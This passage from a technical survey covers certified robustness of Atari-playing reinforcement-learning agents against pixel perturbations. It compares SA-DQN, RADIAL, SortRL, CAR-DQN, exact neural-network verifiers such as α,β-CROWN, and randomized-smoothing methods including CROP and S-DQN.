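The greedy score is not a certificate. It can be too high, because the lowest-rated move now may not be the one that does most harm later. It can also be too low, because loose bounds put actions on the list that no allowed perturbation can force. A standard A3C agent kept all 21 points in Pong under PGD at 1/255 but had a greedy score of −21. SA-DQN's zero in Road Runner may likewise reflect loose bounds, a real weakness, or both.

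An exhaustive search over all listed actions would remove the first kind of error. When the game and the policy are both deterministic, it gives a true lower bound on the score. But the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game, so Oikarinen and colleagues could only run the search on a fragment of Freeway, checking whether the chicken scores its first point within 80 frames. The greedy and exhaustive results agreed in every episode at three of the five budgets tried. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy score was too high in the remaining three. This agreement is good, but small errors have much more time to grow in a full game.

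### A limit built into the network

SA-DQN and RADIAL start from a standard network and train it until the bounds are tight. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. This means that if no pixel changes by more than ε, no action's score changes by more than ε.

The certificate then follows from the gap between the top two action scores. In the worst case, a perturbation of size ε lowers the top score by ε and raises the runner-up's by ε, so the action stays the same as long as the gap exceeds 2ε. The certified radius is therefore at least half the gap. If the top two scores are 0.30 and 0.26, the radius is at least 0.02, or about 5/255. Running the network once gives both the action and its certificate, without bound propagation.

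The building block is an existing design called SortNet. Each unit adds a learned number b_j to each input x_j, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and outputs a weighted sum with fixed weights:

output = Σᵢ (1 − ρ)ρⁱ⁻¹ × (the i-th largest of the |x_j + b_j|), with ρ from 0 up to but not including 1.

If each input changes by at most ε, so does each absolute value, and so do the largest, the second largest, and so on. The weights add up to at most 1, so the output also changes by at most ε. The same holds for every later layer, so interval bounds cannot widen from layer to layer as they can in an ordinary network.

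A SortNet is difficult to train by reinforcement learning. Its unit outputs are never negative, so they drift upwards from layer to layer unless the software subtracts their average, and that average keeps shifting as the agent's play changes during training. SortRL avoids this problem by distillation, in which one network learns to copy another. Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary DQN, the teacher, on the untampered game. They then record 100,000 observations from its play, along with its chosen actions, and train the SortNet student on that fixed set. One term in the loss trains the student to copy the teacher, and its weight shrinks as training goes on. The other term widens the gap between the student's top two scores, but only where the student already agrees with the teacher and the gap is below a set threshold.

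The next table shows average scores under ten-step PGD at three budgets. The SA-DQN and RADIAL figures come from Oikarinen and colleagues, whose agents were all trained for a budget of 1/255.

| Game | Method | Ordinary | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | Certified at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
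| | SortRL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 99.8% |
| | SortRL | 33.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 99.9% |
| Bank Heist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 97.6% |
| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 | 98.1% |
| | SortRL | 1,324 | 1,326 | 1,315 | 1,318 | 99.7% |
| Road Runner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 60.2% |
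| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 99.4% |
| | SortRL | 43,697 | 44,596 | 39,766 | 40,905 | 99.98% |

SortRL's advantage is largest at a budget of 5/255, where it lost less than 1.7 percent of its ordinary score on average over the four games, while RADIAL lost about 18 percent. In Freeway, SortRL scored 27.2 even at 20/255. But the certification rates in the table apply only to 1/255. The scores at 3/255 and 5/255 measure only empirical robustness, although the gaps that would certify those budgets can be computed directly from SortRL's output.

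### Average error and largest error

More recently, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced the fragility of ordinarily trained agents to what training minimizes. A DQN learns by reducing the average error of its action values, but a network that is accurate on average can still be wrong on some input close to every observation.

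Li and colleagues prove that however small a network's average error is, an adversary can still be able to reach a misranked observation from anywhere. For example, if observations are points on a line from 0 to 1, the network might rank the actions correctly except in slivers 0.00001 wide, spaced 0.001 apart. It is then wrong on only 1 percent of observations, but an adversary who can shift an observation by up to 0.001 can always reach a sliver. If the largest error is at most δ, the network can misrank two actions only where their true values are within 2δ of each other, which leaves the adversary far fewer places to exploit. The "infinity" in the title refers to this largest error, as in the ℓ∞ norm.

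Their method, CAR-DQN, approximates the largest error from the batch of moves used in each training step. For each move, it computes the target value from the true observations and finds the allowed perturbation that pushes the network's estimate furthest from that target. It then gives the most weight to the moves with the largest errors. As in SA-DQN, either PGD or a convex relaxation can estimate the worst perturbation.

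In Road Runner, CAR-DQN improved the score more than it improved certifiability. Its convex version scored 49,398 without an attack and 49,456 under PGD at 1/255, compared with 46,224 and 45,990 for RADIAL and 41,492 and 0 for a standard DQN. But the convex version had certificates for only 76.0 percent of its actions, against 99.4 percent for RADIAL, and at 3/255 its score fell to 28,588 while RADIAL's was 42,162. The PGD version of CAR-DQN scored 49,700 without an attack but had no certificates. In Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist, CAR-DQN also certified slightly fewer actions than the best of the older methods.

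Small differences between certification rates deserve little weight. The rate for SA-DQN in Road Runner was 47.5 percent in the original paper, 60.2 percent in tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, and 81.9 percent in tests by Li and colleagues, all at the same budget. The rate depends on the trained network, how tight the verifier's bounds are, and which screens appear during play.

### Does robustness cost points?

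An ideal agent may not have to give up reward to become robust on Atari games. The three-state game suggests such a trade-off, but the adversary in that game can make any state look like any other, which a change of one grey level cannot do to a Pong screen. Suppose that any two true observations that require different moves differ by more than 2ε at some pixel. Then all the true observations within ε of the received one require the same move, so an ideal agent could play perfectly and no adversary within the budget could affect it. This condition is plausible for much of Atari at ε = 1/255, because a ball that shifts position usually changes some pixels by far more than two grey levels.

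Li and colleagues build on the consistency assumption from their 2024 work on the Bellman infinity-error, under which the best ordinary policy is also the best under attack. They now argue that the cases this assumption excludes are negligible because those cases make up a tiny part of the space of possible observations. This argument is less convincing for a game, because observations near a border where the best move changes may be rare among all possible pictures but still come up often in play, for instance when the ball is heading for the edge of the paddle.

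The Atari results fit the view that the loss in score comes mostly from the training method. In Freeway, SA-DQN lost four of 34 points in 2020, RADIAL lost less than one in 2021, and SortRL lost none in 2024. An earlier method, which trained a robust network to imitate a DQN, scored only 239 in Bank Heist, where later robust agents scored over 1,200. These results cover only four games, though, which every paper since has reused. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers picked them because they are easy for Q-learning.

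In their own tests on ProcGen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, the robust agent did score lower than the standard agent. On the levels used for training, its ordinary score was 7 percent lower in Fruitbot, 14 percent lower in Coinrun and 24 percent lower in Jumper. On new levels, it was almost the same in Fruitbot and Coinrun and about 9 percent lower in Jumper. SortRL later beat the standard agent's ordinary score in both Coinrun and Jumper, so robust training does not have to lower the score in those games either.

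Training may not find a policy that is both robust and high-scoring, even when one exists. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary on a two-state toy problem and four simulated robots. Although both methods have the same best policy in theory, training against the adversary lowered the robots' reward when not under attack by 32 to 72 percent. It did make them more robust. The worst of six attacks reduced the reward of a four-legged robot called Ant from 5,381 to −3,107 with ordinary training, but only from 1,709 to 1,648 with adversarial training.

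They blame the optimization process. Gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and stop where no small step helps. A strong adversary creates many such stopping points, where the policies are robust but earn little reward. Their method, BARPO, adjusts the adversary's strength during training. Its policies earned more reward than those trained against the full-strength adversary, both with and without attacks.

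The size of the loss in ordinary reward may not carry over to a DQN on Atari, because the robots' actions are continuous and their training algorithm adjusts action probabilities directly. The loss also varies with the method among robots. RADIAL's version for continuous control raised the ordinary reward of a simulated walker from 3,635 to 5,252 but lowered that of a running robot called Half Cheetah from 5,566 to 4,724.

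*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) still group the SA and RADIAL methods as training with an added robustness penalty, as opposed to training on attacked games. Whoever trains the agent has to choose the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the bounds stay loose and few actions get a certificate, but if it is too large, training can favour a policy that hardly reacts to the screen.

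No choice of penalty avoids the conflict at large budgets. With a budget of half the brightness difference between Pong's ball and its background, an adversary can make both the same grey. Every ball position then looks the same, so an agent that reacts only to the current observation has to make the same move for all of them.

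## How large a network can exact verification handle?

In Road Runner, bound propagation failed to certify more than half of one SA-DQN agent's actions, so it was unclear whether an adversary could change them. Given enough time, an exact verifier can settle such cases by finding a perturbation that changes the action or proving that none exists. The time it needs depends more on how many units a perturbation can switch on or off than on the size of the network.

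### One case for every pattern

Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, each action value is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly, can then determine whether any allowed input with that on/off pattern makes the agent choose another action. To prove that the action never changes, the verifier has to rule this out for every pattern that an allowed input can produce. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns, which for the larger DQN, with 21,632 ReLUs, is a number with 6,512 digits.

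A small perturbation budget makes most on/off patterns impossible, because most units stay on or stay off for every allowed input. If bound propagation leaves 20 units undecided, about a million patterns remain, compared with about 10⁶⁰ if it leaves 200 undecided.

No known algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case. A test set from an annual contest between verifiers shows why by turning logic puzzles into networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each puzzle asks whether its variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions. The network has one hidden unit for each condition and two for each variable, and it has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every such puzzle fast, which nobody knows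 how to do. Many puzzles are still manageable, and four of the competing verifiers solved all 100 in the set, which had up to 100 variables each.

### The question as a mixed-integer program

Many exact verifiers write the search as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output h and a switch d, which must be 0 or 1, have to satisfy

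h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces h = z (the unit is on), and setting d = 0 forces h = 0 (the unit is off).

The program must also encode the budget. An ℓ∞ budget gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit. For an ℓ1 budget, each pixel gets an extra variable at least as large as its change in either direction, and these variables must sum to at most ε. An ℓ2 budget involves squares, so it doesn't fit a linear program.

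Finally, the program describes failure. If a* is the agent's choice at the clean observation, Lazarus and Kochenderfer look for an allowed input x with

Q(x, a) ≥ Q(x, a*) for at least one other action a.

Encoding the "at least one" condition requires more 0-or-1 variables, which select the rival action. If the solver finds values that satisfy every constraint, the pixel values among them are a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the action is certified.

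In the toy network from the earlier bounds example, action A is worth h₁ + h₂ and action B is worth 0.5, so a counterexample needs h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5. No counterexample exists, because h₁ + h₂ is at least 0.55 whether h₁ is on or off.

A solver using branch-and-bound rarely has to check every case. It first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program and a valid lower bound. In the toy network, this bound is 0.55, which is enough to end the search. If the bound is inconclusive, the solver fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1, computes a new bound for each branch, and keeps splitting the branches that remain open. When a bound closes a branch, the solver can skip every pattern in it.

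### Networks with one-bit weights

Early exact verifiers could handle only small ReLU networks. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes work on networks with 300 ReLUs in total, and proposes an exact method for binarized networks, a simpler kind in which most weights are +1 or −1 and each unit outputs only the sign of its weighted sum.

A sign unit still has two cases, so the worst case remains exponential, but small changes can disappear in the first layer. A first-layer unit in the DQN design adds up 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 numbers from the observation. If its weights are +1 or −1, pixel changes totalling 0.01 can move the sum by at most 0.01. If no sum crosses its threshold, every later layer receives the same signs as before. In an ordinary network, the small change also shifts the numbers in later layers.

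Some verifiers translate binarized networks entirely into true-or-false logic. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that one of them scaled to thousands of neurons on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs. Lazarus and Kochenderfer used a mixed-integer program for Atari instead, because such translations need binary inputs and grey levels are not binary.

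They first had to train binarized agents that could play. DQN training uses two networks. One chooses the moves, and the other, a slower-changing copy called the target network, supplies the value of the next observation in the training target. Replacing both with binarized versions of the same design failed. In the game Q*bert, the resulting agent averaged 179 points, barely more than the 148 for random moves.

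Binarized networks are difficult to train partly because a small change in a sign unit's weights either leaves its output unchanged or makes it jump, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. A common workaround, the straight-through estimator, treats the jump as if it had a slope, which makes the gradients inaccurate. A binarized network can also represent fewer functions than an ordinary network with the same architecture.

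Lazarus and Kochenderfer made two changes. They kept the target network at full precision, so that the binarized network learned from finer-grained targets, and they trained a larger version with two more convolutional layers. The rest is ordinary DQN training on random batches drawn from a memory of past moves. (The published pseudocode doesn't quite match this description, because its last line copies only the signs of the weights to the target network.)

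| Game | Plain substitution | Small binarized | Large binarized | Ordinary DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 401 | 807 | 4,019 | 4,113 |
| Breakout | 2.8 | 67 | 156 | 163 |
| Enduro | 0 | 33 | 488 | 501 |
| Pong | −9 | −4 | 18 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 179 | 498 | 2,033 | 2,017 |
| Seaquest | 133 | 872 | 1,698 | 1,707 |
| Space Invaders | 192 | 353 | 589 | 603 |

The networks in the first two columns have the same design, so the difference between them comes from the new training method. The extra layers account for the rest of the improvement. Even with these layers, the large binarized network needs about 21 times less memory than the ordinary DQN.

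### Fifty frames of Q*bert

Lazarus and Kochenderfer tried to prove that each network's action on 50 Q*bert observations would stay the same under every perturbation of ℓ1 size 0.01. The solver had 30 minutes for each proof.

| Network | Average Q*bert score | Actions verified, out of 50 | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 2,017 | 0 | Marabou |
| Small binarized | 498 | 39 | Mixed-integer program |
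| Large binarized | 2,033 | 26 | Mixed-integer program |

The network that was easiest to verify played worst. The large binarized network is more encouraging because it matched the ordinary DQN's score and still had certificates for about half its actions. None of the three played Q*bert well, though, given that the human score in the same comparison was 18,900.

The zero for the ordinary DQN is weak evidence that binarization made the difference, because Lazarus and Kochenderfer changed the solver along with the network. They could have used one solver for all three networks. Their mixed-integer method can represent ReLUs, and *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) lists sign units among those that Marabou accepts. Another option was α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on the CROWN bounds, which already used GPUs in that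 contest, while Marabou ran on CPUs.

The "unverified" actions are also ambiguous. The solver may have found a counterexample, which shows that the agent is fragile, or it may have run out of time, which leaves the question open. Lazarus and Kochenderfer don't separate the two cases, so anywhere from none to all of the small network's 11 unverified actions could be real weaknesses.

The budget was also tiny, allowing a total change of 2.55 grey levels across 28,224 numbers. If observations contain only whole grey levels, an adversary can change one number by one or two levels, or two numbers by one level each. This gives at most 1 + 2n + 2n² possible observations for n = 28,224, or about 1.6 billion. A computer that evaluated 100,000 per second could check them all in about four and a half hours, without a verifier. The mixed-integer program gives a stronger guarantee because it also covers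 fractional grey levels, but those appear only if someone tampers with the observation after processing.

Zhang and colleagues failed to certify any action of a standard DQN, but they used an ℓ∞ budget of one grey level, which permits about 11,000 times as much total change as the budget here. Their result therefore doesn't show what would happen at this smaller budget.

### How current verifiers search

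The leading verifiers have since moved away from general-purpose solvers. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe that the best tools are converging on linear bounds combined with branch-and-bound, running on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, which works this way, won the contest in 2025 and 2026.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, describes the verifier's usual steps. The program first runs a PGD attack from many starting points, because a single counterexample ends the search. If the attack fails, the program computes linear bounds once for the whole region. If these are inconclusive, it splits the region, bounds the pieces in parallel and attacks them again. It reports "verified", "falsified" or, if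 time runs out, "unknown". According to the tutorial, mixed-integer solvers scale poorly partly because they make little use of graphics processors.

The two Greek letters stand for improvements to the bounds. The α is the slope of the lower line under each undecided ReLU. CROWN sets this slope by a fixed rule, whereas the newer program adjusts it by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. In the toy network, gradient ascent would give a slope of 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.55, which is the exact minimum.

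The β makes use of what a split reveals. Consider the branch where h₁ is on, so that 2x − 0.9 cannot be negative. There A equals x + 0.1, which over the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6 can be as low as 0.5, a tie with B. Subtracting β(2x − 0.9), for any β of at least zero, can only lower this formula within the branch, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5 it becomes

x + 0.1 − 0.5(2x − 0.9) = 0.55,

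which proves that A wins. The program never has to work out which values of x belong to the branch, so it can bound thousands of branches at once with the same simple arithmetic.

The tutorial focuses on splitting input ranges, which suits control problems with a few variables. Splitting each of an Atari observation's 28,224 ranges once would produce 2^28,224 pieces. For images, the practical choice is to split on whether a ReLU is on or off, which α,β-CROWN also supports.

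### Where an Atari network would fit

Neither the 25 sets of test problems in the 2025 contest nor the 30 in 2026 include an Atari agent. Several of the networks are comparable in size to the larger DQN, which has about 1.7 million weights and 28,224 inputs. These are α,β-CROWN's results in 2026:

| Test set | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
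| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, larger photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binarized networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verification tools have improved a lot on ACAS Xu, whose networks have 300 ReLUs each. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

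The VGG-16 result shows that a network with far more weights than a DQN is within reach. The perturbations in that set range from a single pixel to the whole image, and the network has an ordinary design, not one chosen to make verification easier. The 2022 failure on Q*bert is therefore weak evidence about what is possible today. A rerun would need some adaptation, since the tutorial describes a verifier that accepts only boxes, in which every input has its own independent range. The smallest box around the Q*bert budget would let all 28,224 inputs change by 2.55 levels at once. But CROWN's bounds also work for ℓ1 budgets, so this obstacle looks modest.

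The results on photographs are harder to apply to a DQN. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks were trained with CROWN bounds, which makes them easier to verify than an ordinary agent. But the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both sets, removed the pictures that basic CROWN could handle, so the remaining problems are harder than average. For a standard DQN with an ℓ∞ budget of one grey level, exact verification would often find a counterexample, since PGD at that budget turns a perfect Pong score into a total defeat. Exact verification would be more informative for the robust agents whose bounds were inconclusive but whose scores stayed high under attack.

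Exact verification is still slow for networks trained to be certifiable. Ladner and colleagues describe tests on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 pictures each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6 percent of the pictures for a seven-layer network and on 14.3 percent for a wider version. The average over the six classifiers was 5 percent. At that rate, an episode of 2,000 decisions would have 100 left unsettled after about 28 hours spent on those alone.

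The traffic-sign results also count against the idea that binarized networks are generally easier to verify, since no tool proved any property in that set. However, most of the properties are false, and the budgets of 1 to 15 grey levels on every pixel are far larger than in the Q*bert test.

The contest's closest match to an Atari agent is a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. In its test problems, an image generator supplies the controller's input, so the verifier searches over four numbers instead of pixels. These are the aircraft's position, its heading and two values that vary the scenery. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. A similar generator for Pong could take the ball's position as an input, but the proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce.

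### Can the verifier be wrong?

A verifier with a mathematical guarantee of soundness can still have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 contest, the judges counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. In 2025, the organizers also found counterexamples that, because of rounding, changed a network's answer on one computer but not on another.

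Some verifier errors are hard to detect. On one image-classifier benchmark, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the problems with counterexamples that an attack could find, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. The scores therefore don't show whether ACT's 77 extra proofs are correct.

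Checkable proofs matter more as verifiers become quicker to write. Over two months, two researchers had the AI system Claude write Vibecheck, which came a close second in the 2026 contest. The organizers hope to eventually require every tool to output a proof when it reports that a property is true, so that people can check the result without trusting the tool.

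## What can be certified by adding random noise?

Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network, while exact verifiers have to work through its ReLUs, which makes their running time depend on the network's design. At every decision, randomized smoothing copies the observation many times, adds different random noise to each copy, runs the network on all of them and averages the action values. The average can change only slowly as the observation changes, which yields a certificate. The guarantee is statistical and covers the agent that acts on these averages (the smoothed policy), not the original agent.

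### Why the network's size does not matter

The method adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the observation, so the noisy copies form a cloud around it. If an adversary moves the observation by a distance that is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely. The network then receives nearly the same mixture of inputs, so its average output is nearly the same. The only assumption about the network is that its outputs stay within a known range.

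Suppose an output always lies between 0 and 1 and averages p over the cloud. It can fall furthest if it equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and the cloud moves straight towards the 0 side. Moving the cloud by an ℓ2 distance d then lowers the average from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If p is 0.90, the boundary is 1.28σ from the centre of the cloud. A move of 0.5σ leaves it 0.78σ away, and the average drops to 0.78. No output with the same range and average can fall further, however large the network.

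### The radius for one action

CROP, the framework of Wu and colleagues, applies this to action values. These do not lie between 0 and 1, so CROP rescales them using the lowest and highest values the network can give, Vmin and Vmax. If Q̃(s, a) is the average value of action a over the noise, its rescaled value is

p = (Q̃(s, a) − Vmin) / (Vmax − Vmin).

Let p₁ belong to the best action and p₂ to the runner-up. A perturbation of size d can lower p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ) at worst and raise p₂ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + d/σ) at most. The best action stays ahead as long as d is below

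r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

which is the certified radius. Raising σ increases the first factor, but it also blurs the observation and draws the averages together, so the best noise level depends on the agent and the game.

The software can only estimate the averages from m noisy copies. CROP therefore subtracts a safety margin from the best action's average and adds it to the runner-up's before computing the radius. The margin is

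(Vmax − Vmin) × √(ln(1/α) / 2m),

where α is the accepted chance that a bound is wrong.

*Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) gives an example with average values of 3 and −3, σ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. If action values can range from −10 to 10, the rescaled values are 0.65 and 0.35. Since Φ⁻¹(0.65) is 0.385 and Φ⁻¹(0.35) is −0.385, exact averages would give a radius of 0.05 × 0.77 = 0.039. With 100 copies, the margin is 12 percent of the range on each side, so the rescaled values become 0.528 and 0.472 and the radius shrinks to 0.007.

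| Range of action values | Exact averages | 10,000 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| −3.5 to 3.5 | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.086 |

These radii are ℓ2 distances, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.039, an adversary can change one pixel value by almost ten grey levels, or 96 values by one level each. To cover a one-level change in every pixel value, the radius must be 0.66 for a four-frame stack or 0.33 for a single frame.

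With α = 0.05, each bound may be wrong up to 5 percent of the time, so some certificates in a long episode could rest on misleading samples. Lowering α a thousandfold would give about 95 percent confidence in all the bounds for 500 decisions together, while widening the margin by only about 80 percent.

The certificate holds for exact average action values, but the agent estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies of its input. When a perturbation is close to the certified radius, the two highest averages can be almost equal, and the agent may pick the wrong action by chance. CROP's agent must still act, so it always takes the action with the highest estimated average.

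### Radii in Freeway and Pong

Wu and colleagues computed radii for agents trained with eight methods, including ordinary DQN, training on noisy frames, training on attacked frames, both versions of SA-DQN, and RADIAL. They used 10,000 copies per decision and averaged the results over ten episodes of 500 decisions.

In Freeway, RADIAL had the largest radii at every noise level up to σ = 1, where they reached about 1.6. Its radii fell slightly at higher noise levels, but the radii of both SA-DQN agents kept growing and passed 2.0 at σ = 4. The agents trained normally, on noisy frames, or on attacked frames had small radii at every noise level.

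A radius of 2.0 covers a change of three grey levels in every pixel value in a four-frame stack. The PGD version of SA-DQN reached this radius, although bound propagation had not certified any of that agent's actions for a change of even one level. Smoothing can therefore give guarantees for a network whose propagated bounds are too loose to be useful, but these guarantees apply to the smoothed version of the agent.

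In Pong, the convex version of SA-DQN did best, but the certified radii were much smaller. They stayed near or below 0.1 even at σ = 0.1, and most agents did best with σ between 0.01 and 0.03. A radius of 0.1 is too small to cover changing every pixel by one intensity level, whereas bound propagation had certified every action of the convex SA-DQN agent against that change.

The radii in Pong rise and fall with each point, over a cycle of about 80 steps. They are small when the ball sets off towards the opponent, since the agent has nothing urgent to do. They grow after the opponent returns the ball and rise quickly as it approaches the agent's paddle, when a wrong move would lose the point. They drop sharply once the opponent misses and the ball leaves the screen.

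This pattern is reassuring. The radius depends on the gap between the two best actions, which is small when the choice hardly matters, so many of the decisions that are easiest to change are also the least harmful to change. Some of Pong's actions are also interchangeable, which narrows the gap without adding danger.

### Certified agents that play badly

Smoothing can ruin an agent's play. Sun and colleagues smoothed existing agents with noise of σ = 0.1 in Pong and Freeway and 0.05 in Road Runner, and recorded the agents' average scores over five games without an attack. The table also includes their own agent, S-DQN.

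| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 21.0 | 34.0 | 48,320 |
| Standard DQN with noise | −20.8 | 22.2 | 29,640 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 30.0 | 46,680 |
| SA-DQN with noise | −21.0 | 22.2 | 18,520 |
| RADIAL | 21.0 | 32.6 | 39,620 |
| RADIAL with noise | −21.0 | 22.2 | 13,420 |
| S-DQN built on standard DQN | 20.4 | 34.0 | 47,480 |
| S-DQN built on RADIAL | 21.0 | 33.0 | 39,380 |

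The older agents fail because nobody trained them to play with this much noise. At σ = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 25 grey levels, while SA-DQN and RADIAL train agents to handle changes of one level.

The smoothed SA-DQN agent lost every point in Pong but had an average certified radius of 0.0615. The certificate is valid, but it guarantees that the agent will keep making losing moves. In Freeway, the three older agents all averaged exactly 22.2 points with noise, with the same spread between games. They probably all moved up constantly, regardless of traffic. This policy still gets the chicken across the road some of the time and, like any constant policy, is easy to certify.

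This casts some doubt on the large Freeway radii at σ = 4, where the noise's standard deviation is four times the full brightness range. Wu and colleagues report that the scores of the SA-DQN and RADIAL agents held up even at that noise level. They measured episodes of 500 decisions and averaged 10,000 copies, which may preserve information that a smaller sample loses. The Pong comparison also puts the older agents at a disadvantage, because σ = 0.1 is well above the range that suits them.

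Deploying the agent without noise would restore its score, but the certificate would no longer apply. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), a study of agents that must find routes without colliding, smoothing at σ = 0.10 lowered the success rate without attacks to about 65 percent for all the policies tested. The study therefore recommends deploying the unsmoothed policy and treats the certificate only as a check on how smoothly the trained policy behaves.

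### Counting votes and removing the noise

Sun and colleagues also criticize CROP's formula because it depends on the range of action values. CROP estimates this range from sample episodes, and they warn that the radius will be too large if those episodes miss the true extremes. CROP guards against this by moving any value outside the estimated range to the nearest end before averaging. The certificate is then valid for an agent that plays by these clipped values, although clipping can erase the difference between two good actions. Their stronger objection is that a few extreme values widen the range and shrink the radius at every decision, as the earlier example shows.

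S-DQN doesn't need the range because it counts votes. Each noisy copy counts as one vote for the action the network rates highest, and the agent plays the action with the most votes. Vote shares always lie between 0 and 1, so they can replace p₁ and p₂ in the formula. With 95 of 100 votes for one action and 5 for another, σ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the radius is 0.094 after applying the safety margin. But votes don't reflect how much better one action is than another, so an action that is slightly better on most copies can beat one that is far better on the rest.

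S-DQN places a denoiser network in front of an already trained DQN to restore the score. Training adjusts only the denoiser. One part of the loss penalizes errors in reconstructing the clean observation, and the other penalizes errors in the action values that the DQN computes from the denoised image. Training on 300,000 frames took about 12 hours. The certificate is unaffected because the noise is added before the denoiser and the proof treats the two networks as one.

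These are the average radii, with 100 copies per decision:

| Smoothed agent | Pong | Freeway | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN, CROP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN, CROP | 0.0615 | 0.0665 | 0 |
| RADIAL, CROP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S-DQN built on standard DQN | 0.0619 | 0.0774 | 0.0502 |
| S-DQN built on RADIAL | 0.1044 | 0.1134 | 0.0576 |

The number of noisy copies can explain why RADIAL gets zero in Freeway here but came first in CROP's own tests. With 100 copies, CROP can certify a radius only if the best action leads by 24 percent of the value range. With 10,000 copies, a lead of 2.4 percent is enough. The table therefore doesn't show that RADIAL is fragile, only that CROP needs many more copies than S-DQN.

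The sample size also limits the radius that S-DQN can certify. Even if the agent chooses the same action for all 100 noisy copies, the safety margin caps the radius at 1.16σ, which is 0.116 in Freeway and 0.058 in Road Runner. The version built on RADIAL comes within a few percent of both caps. With 10,000 copies, the cap would nearly double to 2.25σ.

S-DQN's radii are all too small to cover a one-level change to every pixel, a change against which bound propagation can often certify robustness. However, a radius of 0.1134 covers a 28-level change to a single pixel value, far outside an ℓ∞ budget of one level.

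*CAMP in the Odyssey* uses nearly the same radius formula during training, by adding a loss that widens the gap between the two highest action values on noisy observations.

### An attack that allows for the noise

Ordinary PGD is a poor test of a smoothed agent because it computes a perturbation for the observation without noise, and the noise the agent then adds can weaken or cancel the perturbation's effect. Sun and colleagues built S-PGD, a version that adds fresh noise at every step of the search and follows the gradient through the denoiser and the DQN together.

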